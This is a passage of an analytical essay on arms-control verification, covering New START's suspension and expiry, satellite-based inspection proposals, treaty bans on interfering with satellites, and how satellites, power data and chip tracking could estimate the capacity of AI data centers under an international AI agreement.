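The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. (Morić and Korda date the last ones to 2021, apparently by mistake.) The parties continued to exchange data and notifications, and in early 2021 President Joe Biden and President Vladimir Putin extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally exempted its bases from inspection. It complained that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from traveling to the United States.

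In February 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He accused the Americans of wanting to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia while "they keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities". According to *The Aftermath*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the treaty's expiry, he made Russia's return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine, and wanted future talks to include Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and took countermeasures. By June 2023 it was withholding its own database, notifications about missiles and launchers, and telemetry, and had stopped facilitating Russian inspections.

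Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits, and they continued to notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The effect on Article X was less clear. The published accounts do not list non-interference among the things either side was withholding, but Russia had suspended the whole treaty, and the promise to keep to 1,550 warheads did not cover interference with satellites.

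| Measure | From mid-2023 until expiry | After February 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on launchers and warheads | Both governments said they were observing them | No treaty limits |
| Inspections | None | No longer required |
| Database and notifications of movements | Withheld by both sides | No longer required |
| Telemetry exchange | Withheld by both sides | No longer required |
| Launch notifications (1988 agreement) | Continued | Continued |
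| Promises on interference and concealment | Binding in the American view, but Russia had suspended the treaty | Expired |

The next two years gave some indication of what NTM could do without the treaty's inspections and data exchanges. The State Department reported in January 2025 that it had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty limits. It also judged that Russia had probably been close to the deployed warhead limit for much of 2024 and might at times have exceeded it by a small number. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the judgment about warheads came from NTM, since no inspector had visited a Russian base for years.

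Morić and Korda conclude that satellites and other remote methods could detect significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection. The State Department's findings support this only weakly. Russia apparently did not attempt a large violation, so American monitoring was never tested against one. The judgment about warheads was also vague, and analysts probably based it partly on old declarations. In its last report, for September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. Anyone who knew that figure could have guessed that Russia was still near the limit in 2024.

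### The expiry and the unanswered offer

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's central numerical limits for a year after it expired, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me". New START expired on February 5, 2026, and for the first time since 1972 the United States and Russia had no agreed limits on their long-range nuclear forces.

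Accounts of the American response differ. The Federation of American Scientists says Trump apparently did not reply before the deadline. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned the offer down. Both may be right, because after the deadline his administration called for a different agreement that would include China. The summary of *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, likewise says that Washington had refused dialogue.

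On the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that American and Russian officials had negotiated overnight and that the two countries might informally keep observing its limits. Neither president had approved this, and Axios did not mention verification. The idea does not seem to have led to anything. According to DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was still complaining in late September that talks on a replacement had not begun.

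Even if Washington had accepted Putin's offer, it would have had to check the limits by satellite without any New START promise to protect the satellites. It would also have had trouble checking the warhead limit, because a count of launchers would not reveal warheads added to existing missiles. The United States has 400 deployed ICBMs with one warhead each, and according to the Federation of American Scientists about half of them could carry three. Putting two more warheads on each of 200 missiles would add 400 warheads without new silos. The federation estimates that Russia could add a similar number to its own ICBMs. Such work would take time and special equipment.

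### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and issued a four-point statement, printed in full in the Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The fourth point repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and says the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It does not set a date, limit any weapon or mention monitoring. At a news conference afterward, Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and said nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

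The next day, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no basis for expecting negotiations soon, much less for discussing their format. According to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE's report *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), he also wanted any future agreement to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. China has long refused to negotiate reductions on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Kimball's December 2026 article reports that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China.

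The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China might one day accept a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. China could probably agree without giving anything up, because it would be unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loaded every launcher. But the council warns that the cap could become unstable without formal verification. A government that could not count the other side's missiles would be tempted to plan against its highest estimate.

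### Inspections by satellite

Three months before New START expired, Morić and Korda had published a proposal for checking such a cap. They assume that Russia will not readmit inspectors soon, so they propose that each country monitor the other by satellite and make its own weapons easier to see, an approach they call "cooperative technical means". Each government would have to display its weapons to the other side's satellites as well as refrain from interfering with those satellites. The agreement could be a treaty or an informal political arrangement, and it would restore New START's limits, data exchange, notifications and promise of non-interference.

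The displays would go well beyond START I's open roofs. The inspecting side would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the door while a satellite passed over. Submarines in port would open their missile hatches. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry painted codes large enough to read from orbit, so analysts could match each one to the database. To show how many warheads a missile carried, a crew would remove its nose cover and expose the reentry vehicles to the camera.

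Satellites are much better than they were in the 1970s. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from the echoes of microwave pulses, works at night and through cloud. Analysts can compare two radar passes to detect tire tracks that an ordinary photograph doesn't show. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads around warhead stores with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that a truck would leave a trace. They cite an estimate that crews need about 12 hours to load an SS-18 into its silo. If satellites pass more often than that, a crew can't easily finish between passes.

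Seeing what is inside a launcher is harder. The best commercial satellite cameras resolve about 30 centimeters, and in one such picture of an open submarine, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were loaded missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites do better, and a classified picture that Trump posted in 2019 showed that an American satellite could resolve 10 centimeters or less. Even so, a host could put an inflatable dummy in an empty silo or a cover over a full one. The proposal would let the host paint missiles in distinctive colors or put radar reflectors in empty silos, but these measures help only if the host is honest.

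Counting warheads by satellite is a more serious problem. Under New START, inspectors could keep the missile's front section in sight while the host moved it, so that nobody could remove a warhead on the way. A satellite can observe the missile for only a few minutes. The crew needs time beforehand to open the silo and take off the nose cover, and could use that time to remove an extra warhead. Morić and Korda answer that the host would learn which missile to display too late to change it. That is difficult to arrange, because enough time to prepare the missile may also be enough to tamper with it. Counting reentry vehicles also requires an ordinary camera, so cloud could ruin the picture.

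A satellite also can't tell a real warhead from a dummy, but the count would still give an upper limit, and a government would gain little by passing off dummies as warheads. Remote checks would disturb a base less than a team of inspectors would, so the parties could agree to more of them. In the earlier example of 30 overloaded missiles out of 300, twenty reliable checks a year would raise the chance of finding at least one from 65 to 88 percent, but the checks would be reliable only if the problem of tampering were solved.

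Morić and Korda are inconsistent about how well the whole system would work. At one point they say it could provide the same mutual transparency as New START, but elsewhere only that confidence might approach New START's level over time. The more cautious claim is easier to defend. They also overstate the strengths of their main precedent, SALT II. They write that the SALT agreements provided for short-notice inspections, which they did not, and that both parties observed SALT II until 1986 without using concealment that would impede verification, which overlooks the Soviet encryption of telemetry from SS-25 tests.

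Russia objected to more than inspectors. In 2023 it also stopped sending its database and notifications, although neither required foreigners to visit Russian bases, and its 2025 offer excluded all verification. Morić and Korda's proposal would require Russia to reverse both decisions and then open silos on request. The proposal removes one obstacle to an agreement, but Ryabkov said in February 2026 that Russia would not even begin a strategic dialogue without "far-reaching shifts" in American policy toward it.

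## Whether the ban on interference protected satellites

From 1972 until February 2026, at least one treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, from interfering with some of each other's satellites. There is no public record of either country destroying one of the other's satellites in those years. The ban may have worked, but both governments may also have had other reasons for restraint, since they had left each other's satellites alone for more than a decade before agreeing to it.

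### What the clauses left out

Each non-interference clause protected only the other party's NTM, and only when that party was using them to check compliance with that particular treaty. Brookings' *Neither Star Wars nor Sanctuary* (2016) describes the clauses more broadly, as agreements not to interfere with the operation of each other's satellites. None of the clauses banned anti-satellite weapons (ASATs), which destroy or disable satellites. A government could develop an ASAT, test it on a target it had launched itself, and keep it ready without violating the clauses.

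In a 2020 study for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the American government on space, Gleason and Riesbeck list satellites that might count as NTM. Imaging satellites and those that record radio signals are the obvious ones. Missile-warning satellites may count because they detect the heat of test launches. They also suggest GPS satellites, which carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions and could help check compliance with nuclear test bans. The legal case for including GPS is doubtful because the 1963 test ban has no non-interference clause, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has one, is not in force.

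Gleason and Riesbeck argue that this vagueness produced a de facto ban on interfering with any of the other side's military and intelligence satellites. The two governments may have behaved that way, but American officials had read the law more narrowly. In November 1976 a panel of outside advisers warned the White House that many likely targets of a Soviet anti-satellite weapon were "military support" satellites that the treaties did not protect.

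### Two weapons programs and a failed negotiation

The Soviet Union had resumed ASAT tests that year, less than a year after American and Soviet crews docked in orbit, according to the historian Aaron Bateman (2023, *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*). The panel wanted an American weapon too, but mainly because Soviet satellites could locate American warships anywhere in the world and send their positions directly to ships and submarines armed with long-range missiles.

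A White House official summarized the panel's advice for President Gerald Ford's national security adviser (Smith, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Chief of the Office of Assistant Director (Smith)*). The panel wanted a weapon by the end of 1980 that could attack six to ten low-flying satellites in a week. It thought Soviet photographic satellites might also become targets in some circumstances, although the 1972 promise protected these most clearly. The panel expected that in a crisis the Soviets would decide whether to attack based on military usefulness. Some intelligence officials feared that an American anti-satellite weapon would provoke the Soviets into interfering with reconnaissance satellites, even in peacetime. Ford approved the program in his last two days in office.

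President Jimmy Carter tried to negotiate limits on ASATs. His senior advisers agreed on possible terms for a treaty at a meeting recorded by the State Department. The treaty would ban testing ASATs in space, using them, and interfering with "any of the other side's space systems". The word "any" would have closed the gap that Ford's panel had identified. But the terms allowed electronic warfare against satellites in wartime and let both sides test electronic weapons against objects in space. Carter wrote "seems in conflict" on his copy and drew arrows to the ban on testing ASATs and the permission to test electronic weapons. The two terms did conflict if jammers counted as ASATs.

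The advisers decided to start with a smaller proposal, an agreement that attacking a satellite was a hostile act. New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space* recounts that in November 1977 Carter wrote to Leonid Brezhnev that the Soviet weapon was destabilizing and that the United States had voluntarily gone without one. He could say this because the weapon Ford had approved did not exist yet.

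The two sides first met in Helsinki in June 1978. The CIA's *ASAT Arms Control Paper* reports that the Soviets seemed open to an agreement on hostile acts, which the paper treats as a form of mutual non-interference, but would not discuss a ban on testing in space. Their refusal is a little surprising, because a test ban would have preserved the Soviet lead. Carter's advisers had ordered a study of whether the United States should accept that lead or wait until it had caught up. The Soviets also insisted that any agreement cover the American space shuttle, presumably because a spacecraft that can retrieve a satellite for repair could also seize another country's satellite.

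The talks continued into 1979 without producing an agreement and stalled after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments discussed a new promise of non-interference, which suggests that they did not think the old one covered enough.

In the 1980s the Soviets became more eager than the Americans to limit ASATs. In August 1983 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, offered to stop testing ASATs and proposed that both countries dismantle them. Bateman connects the offer to President Ronald Reagan's plan, announced that March, for defenses against ballistic missiles. Many of the technologies for shooting down missiles could also shoot down satellites, so a limit on ASATs would have restricted the defenses. Reagan's officials concluded that this was the purpose of the offer, and he refused any limits on military activities in space. Mikhail Gorbachev later told Reagan that the Soviet Union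 could use ASATs against defenses stationed in orbit.

### Suspected interference

In late 1975 intense infrared light from Soviet territory reached American missile-warning satellites, and press reports alleged that the Soviets were blinding the satellites with lasers. The State Department's review of SALT I compliance attributed the light to large fires at breaks in natural gas pipelines and found that American monitoring had not suffered. This explanation is plausible, since the satellites were designed to detect very hot sources. But the government that offered it also wanted a second SALT agreement, and outsiders could not examine the sensor data.

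In 1984 the Heritage Foundation cited press reports that the Soviet Union had been jamming American satellites that monitored its missile tests, beginning after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. Unnamed intelligence experts described the interference as precise, deliberate and timed to coincide with test flights. If they were right, this was a clearer case of interference than encryption. The timing alone is weaker evidence that the interference was deliberate, since radars and transmitters at a test range are also busiest during a test. The foundation used the reports to argue that the United States should finish testing its own anti-satellite weapon.

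Even proven jamming might not have violated a binding treaty. The Interim Agreement had expired, and the Senate had never approved SALT II. The ABM Treaty was in force, but its ban on interference protected satellites used to verify limits on missile defenses, and these satellites were reportedly being used to monitor tests of offensive missiles. The Americans could have argued that the same satellites were used for both purposes.

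The public record may also omit some cases of interference. Gleason and Riesbeck report that, as of 2020, the United States did not publicly attribute interference with its satellites, partly because doing so might reveal what it could detect. A government can conceal a few minutes of jamming much more easily than the destruction of a satellite, which leaves debris that other countries can track. We can therefore be fairly confident that the two countries did not destroy each other's satellites, but much less confident that they never jammed them.

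### Why nobody attacked

James Clay Moltz, quoted in *Space Security*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union left each other's satellites alone to protect their own. In his account, they gradually accepted limits on weapons "in return for safe access to the space environment" for reconnaissance, early warning and other uses.

The timing supports him, because restraint began before the 1972 promises. It also extended to satellites that the promises did not cover. The promises therefore cannot explain the early restraint, and they can explain the safety of communications satellites only if Soviet officers thought those satellites might count as national technical means.

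But fear of retaliation in kind is not a complete explanation either. In the late 1970s the Soviets had an ASAT and the Americans, who relied heavily on their satellites, did not. Koplow (2020), in *Deterrence as the MacGuffin*, argues that deterrence is less reliable in space than in nuclear strategy because some countries depend on satellites more than others. A country with few satellites has less to fear from an exchange of attacks.

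The risk of escalation probably mattered more. A government that loses a missile-warning satellite may suspect that a nuclear attack is coming. Attacks on satellites used in conventional war carry the same risk, because one satellite may support both conventional forces and nuclear deterrence. *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk: A Mirage* makes this connection.

The promises still had some uses. Accepting verification from orbit in 1972 made it harder for the Soviets to object to the satellites that carried it out. Gleason and Riesbeck expect a binding promise to slow a decision to interfere, because military lawyers would raise the treaty before a commander could act. This would matter most for jamming a satellite or dazzling it with a laser, since the effects may be temporary and the victim is unlikely to start a war over them. The public evidence is weakest for these kinds of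 interference. Self-interest explains the absence of outright attacks better than the treaties do, but the treaties may have prevented some lesser interference, though nobody can now count how much.

### Whether the habit became law

Customary international law can bind countries that haven't signed a treaty. A custom becomes law when states generally follow it because they believe they are legally obliged to. Koplow (2009), in *ASAT-isfaction*, argues that customary law already restricts the testing and wartime use of ASATs, though a treaty could add substantially to these restrictions. The repeated promises not to interfere with NTM, followed by decades in which satellites flew undisturbed, are natural evidence for a customary rule against interference.

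Treaties sometimes change the behavior of states that never joined them. *Antisatellite Weapons and International Law* gives the example of antipersonnel landmines, whose use has declined even among countries outside the 1997 treaty that bans them. The example suits a treaty with many parties, so the CFE Treaty and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty strengthen Koplow's argument by extending the promise not to interfere with national technical means well beyond the two superpowers.

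The case against a customary rule is stronger. Most of the clauses were promises between the same two countries, and each was tied to one treaty. The negotiators kept rewriting the promise, so they evidently did not assume it would survive without a treaty. If the two governments held back out of self-interest, their restraint does not show that they felt legally bound. In 1979 a scholar at the Soviet Academy of Sciences was still arguing that satellite observation became unlawful when it went beyond checking compliance with treaties. American silence about interference further weakens the case for a customary rule, because a state that wants others to recognize a rule usually has to protest when someone breaks it.

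In a separate argument about the treaty text itself, *An Inference about Interference* (Koplow, 2014) holds that any further ASAT test that created debris would break the existing clauses, because the debris would sooner or later interfere with satellites used for verification. Much of the argument depends on "sooner or later." If a debris cloud gave each of ten such satellites a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each year, the chance of at least one hit over twenty years would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Koplow could answer that having to dodge debris is itself interference, even if nothing hits the satellite.

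Governments do not seem to have adopted this reading. In November 2021, while New START was in force, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and left a large cloud of debris. The United States condemned the test but later certified that Russia had complied with New START in 2021.

### Four futures and what has happened since

Gleason and Riesbeck wrote before New START, then due to expire in February 2021, was extended for five years. They described four ways the United States and Russia might behave without the treaty.

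| Future | What the governments do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate restraint | The United States and Russia each choose not to interfere, without an agreement | Interference stays at its old level, but attacks become more likely in a crisis |
| Bilateral agreement | They make a new promise about NTM, separate from any limit on weapons | Stability in space stays about the same |
| Multilateral agreement | Other countries join, or the UN Security Council adopts a resolution | Stability improves |
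| No restraint | They interfere routinely, even in peacetime | Stability deteriorates badly, and each side knows less about the other's nuclear forces |

In every case the United States would need its satellites more, because inspections and data exchanges would have ended. Russia would also be free to hide more at its test ranges. Gleason and Riesbeck thought a bilateral promise, either a treaty or a nonbinding memorandum, was feasible because it would only restore what both countries had accepted for decades. They suggested that the United States might have to identify the satellites it wanted to protect, ending an ambiguity that both governments had found useful.

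The main 2026 assessment is CSIS's *A New Era*, written after the treaty expired by Sean Wilson, a former White House director of international space policy. He notes that the treaty's promise of non-interference has ended but does not report any attack or new interference. The situation therefore looks most like Gleason and Riesbeck's scenario of separate restraint, in which each government decides to continue the old practice. The match is loose because neither government is known to have made that decision.

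A bilateral promise also looks harder to obtain than Gleason and Riesbeck expected. Wilson reports that Russia demands a wider agreement that also covers missile defense and space. The United States has long refused, and its planned Golden Dome missile defense gives it another reason to refuse. Wilson also worries that Russia's declining space industry could make it more willing to act as a spoiler. American intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Placing such a weapon in orbit would break the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, regardless of any promise Russia had made about NTM.

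The two treaties on underground nuclear explosions still contain a narrow explicit ban on interference, so Gleason and Riesbeck slightly overstated the case when they wrote that New START's end would leave none anywhere in international law. The Outer Space Treaty also requires its parties to act with "due regard" for each other's interests in space and to consult before activities that might cause harmful interference. Many scholars think deliberate interference would violate this duty, but the treaty has no provision on who would settle a dispute. Brown (2020), in *Conflict on the Final Frontier*, finds the law deficient on deliberate interference that falls short of an armed attack, as most jamming, hacking and laser dazzling would.

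### Private satellites and China

Negotiators in 1972 could assume that governments owned the satellites that mattered. Private companies now operate hundreds of satellites that photograph the whole Earth, and Ukrainian soldiers use commercial satellite internet to direct artillery and fly drones, according to FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025). New START protected each party's national technical means but did not mention companies. The United States might have argued that the treaty protected a commercial satellite while it photographed a Russian silo for the government. That argument would have been much weaker for a satellite owned by a company in a third country, even if the US government bought the same picture.

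Military customers also make a commercial satellite more attractive to attack. Beaulieu (2023), in *State Practice and Military Objectives*, responds to Koplow's argument that the United States violates the law of war by mixing military and civilian functions on the same satellites. The rule, from a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to keep civilian objects away from military targets where feasible. Rules that depend on a satellite's purpose, as the NTM clauses did, are hard to apply to satellites that serve both functions.

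China belongs to the Outer Space Treaty but was never a party to the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, so their expiry did not change its obligations. Gleason and Riesbeck expected China to follow American and Russian conduct and to feel freer to interfere with satellites once those two countries abandoned their promise not to. They offered little evidence for this, and China had developed an anti-satellite missile while the promise was in force, using it in 2007 to destroy one of its own weather satellites.

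Wilson sees China as a more promising partner than Russia because China and the United States, the two largest investors in space, have the most to lose there. He suggests reviving US-China talks on space security to cover destructive missile tests and interference with sensitive satellites. Talks would be a modest start because they bind no one, but they would include China, which all the bilateral clauses left out.

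## What can be seen of AI data centers from outside

Protecting satellites would help an AI agreement only if satellites can gather useful evidence about AI compute. They can gather a good deal, because the largest AI data centers cover many acres, use as much electricity as a city, and turn nearly all of it into heat. But most of this evidence indicates how large a site is, not what its computers are doing, which many proposed AI rules would govern.

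*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of NTM for AI, which includes satellite images, measurements of energy use, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers. The term has a narrower meaning in arms control, so a promise not to interfere with NTM would probably not protect customs records or whistleblowers, though they may be valuable.

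### Construction and cooling

Large data centers are easiest to notice while crews are building them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Free, low-resolution pictures showed disturbed ground in October 2024, a day before the developer, Khazna, announced that work had begun. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. A picture from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear nearly complete until August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase, but outsiders could use the pictures to track construction without relying on its press releases.

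Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so satellites can photograph one many times before it opens. Pictures of the open foundations may show where the rows of computers will stand.

A finished data hall looks much like a warehouse. The most detailed public guide to telling them apart is Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the research institute compiles its database of large AI data centers. Its analysts look for a combination of cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. None of these is conclusive alone. A substation may serve a neighboring factory, and in China substations are often inside buildings.

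Cooling equipment is the best visible guide to capacity, because a site has to remove about as much heat as its computers produce. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They multiply this by the number of units, then divide by a factor that accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. The result is an estimate of the site's IT power, the electricity its computers can use.

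Analysts counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Other estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so if the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true value is probably between about 70 and 140.

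The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious cooling equipment from above, although they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more computing into each room.

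These results also depend heavily on open records. The analysts often learn of a site from the news, a permit or a company announcement before they look for it in satellite pictures. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone could reliably identify large data centers without first knowing roughly where they are. A secretive government could withhold permits and announcements, though a rival's intelligence agency would also have better pictures than Epoch AI can buy. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where such records are relatively easy to find.

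### Heat and electricity

An ordinary photograph shows that a data center has cooling equipment, but not whether the equipment is running. A thermal camera might show this, because it records heat from roofs, cooling units and substations. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research, so there is little public evidence yet of how well it works. Heat would suggest that a site was active, but factories also give off heat, and clouds block thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones.

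Electrical equipment gives a second estimate of capacity. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the local utility had published a satellite picture labeling one substation as 8 megawatts and a planned one as 150. A later picture showed a third substation about as large as the second, from which the federation's analyst inferred another 150 megawatts. The utility's figures agreed, but it had announced the extra 150 megawatts five months before the date of the picture, so this was not a blind test. Many sites also draw power from distant plants, so the absence of generators on the site proves little.

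Memphis also provided the closest AI counterpart to counting missile silos. According to the federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Because the permit limited the number of turbines, the photographs could be used directly to check compliance. The company began removing turbines after residents complained, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. The first photographs were taken from an airplane, which a foreign government could not lawfully have sent over Memphis. It would have had to rely on satellite pictures, and the federation thinks the turbines could have been counted from those too.

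Electricity records could reveal more than photographs. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less when they are empty. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and refrigerated warehouses also draw power steadily. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation, or a spy, to get the records.

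*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests comparing electricity data with a government's list of declared data centers. A large, unexplained load might indicate an undeclared data center. The paper acknowledges that governments guard detailed information about their power grids, which are obvious targets in a war.

### Chip shipments

AI chips are hard to photograph but fairly easy to trace to their makers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Only three firms make the special memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

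Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used sales and ownership information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China, without naming the owners. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

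This evidence puts an upper bound on how much compute anyone could be hiding, but knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. The evidence also comes mostly from companies and customs offices. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center, but only if the governments concerned agreed.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites. If they can do this efficiently, the size of any one building matters less.

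### From megawatts to operations

Some AI laws and proposals set thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. With several assumptions, an analyst can work out from a site's estimated power roughly how many operations it could perform.

A site with 100 megawatts of IT power would need perhaps 120 to 140 megawatts in total. Epoch AI compares chips of different makes by converting their performance into that of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that developers often use for training.

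In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana had 1,037 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 818,000 H100s. It put the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts and the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s. The table applies each site's ratio of H100 equivalents to megawatts to the 100-megawatt site. It assumes that the chips run for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, and achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

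| Step | With New Carlisle's ratio | With Abilene's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 789 | 1,237 |
| H100-equivalents at 100 megawatts | 78,900 | 123,700 |
| Maximum operations per second | 1.56 × 10²⁰ | 2.45 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations per second at 40 percent | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 9.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Operations in 90 days | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 × 10²⁶ |

The European Union's AI Act already has such a threshold. A general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. The 100-megawatt site could perform that many operations in one to two days, and about 50 to 75 times as many in 90 days.

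The analyst does not need precise assumptions to conclude that the site could pass the European threshold. Even if she has overestimated the site's power by a factor of 1.4 and the developer uses 16-bit numbers, which halves the H100's speed, the lower figure is still about 1.7 × 10²⁶. A higher threshold would be harder to apply. If she has underestimated the power by the same factor, the upper figure rises to about 1.1 × 10²⁷, so she could not be sure whether the site could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

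A data center's compute depends almost as much on the type of chip as on the power. New Carlisle has more IT power than Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, but about a quarter less compute. Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI usually infers them from what the owner was buying at the time.

Owners can also replace old chips with better ones. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's IT power will rise from 237 megawatts in September 2026 to 395 in the third quarter of 2028, and its compute from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who assumed that compute grew in proportion to power would expect only about 330,000. The Interim Agreement had a similar weakness, because it limited the number of silos but let the Soviet Union put larger missiles in them.

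### Capacity is not use

The calculation shows what the site could do in 90 days, but not whether anyone trained a model there. The same chips can answer questions from millions of customers, run scientific experiments, or switch between the two. The building, cooling equipment and power lines look the same from orbit in every case.

A picture may not reveal who is using a data center. AI companies rent computers from firms such as Amazon and Oracle, often on secret terms. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, although the site has been operating for some time and Google owns the chips.

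Better measurements of power would help only a little. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that power use might distinguish developing a model from serving customers, but not one kind of training from another. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful, reporting that detailed power data from equipment inside a data center do not yet reliably reveal the type of work, even when the operator is not trying to disguise it. Satellite measurements of a roof's warmth provide much less information.

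The UN's advisers say that tamper-detecting meters inside data centers could record how much energy the chips use and how much data they exchange, but not what they are computing.

Missile silos were easier to monitor than data centers because the Interim Agreement limited the silos themselves, which analysts could see in photographs. Once analysts knew that a new hole in the ground was a silo, they could add it to the count. Silos also have hardly any civilian use, while data centers have many, so analysts can infer little from a data center's existence about whether its owner is breaking a rule on training.

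A limit on training runs is more like New START's limit on warheads, which depended on inspectors. Training runs are somewhat harder to verify, though. An inspector could count reentry vehicles under a cover in one visit, but a computation leaves no object to count when it ends. Someone must have kept a record of the computation, and the inspector needs a way to tell whether that record is true.

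### Small, scattered and hidden sites

Smaller data centers are harder to identify from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding them. Below that size, cooling equipment looks more like that on ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more buildings to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their figure of 10 megawatts on one public test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer used software to look for data centers in satellite pictures. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish a firm boundary, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

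The number of large sites is manageable. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, including those that did no AI work. That was probably too low, and companies have built many more since. But American analysts were tracking more than 1,600 Soviet ICBM launchers in 1972. The same estimate put the number of sites above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, which would be much harder to watch.

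Many proposed training limits correspond to sites in this harder range. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict limits, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Under the assumptions above, a 90-day run at each limit would need roughly the following capacity.

| Operations in the training run | H100-equivalents needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 160 | 0.1–0.2 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 1.3–2.1 megawatts |
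| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 13–21 megawatts |
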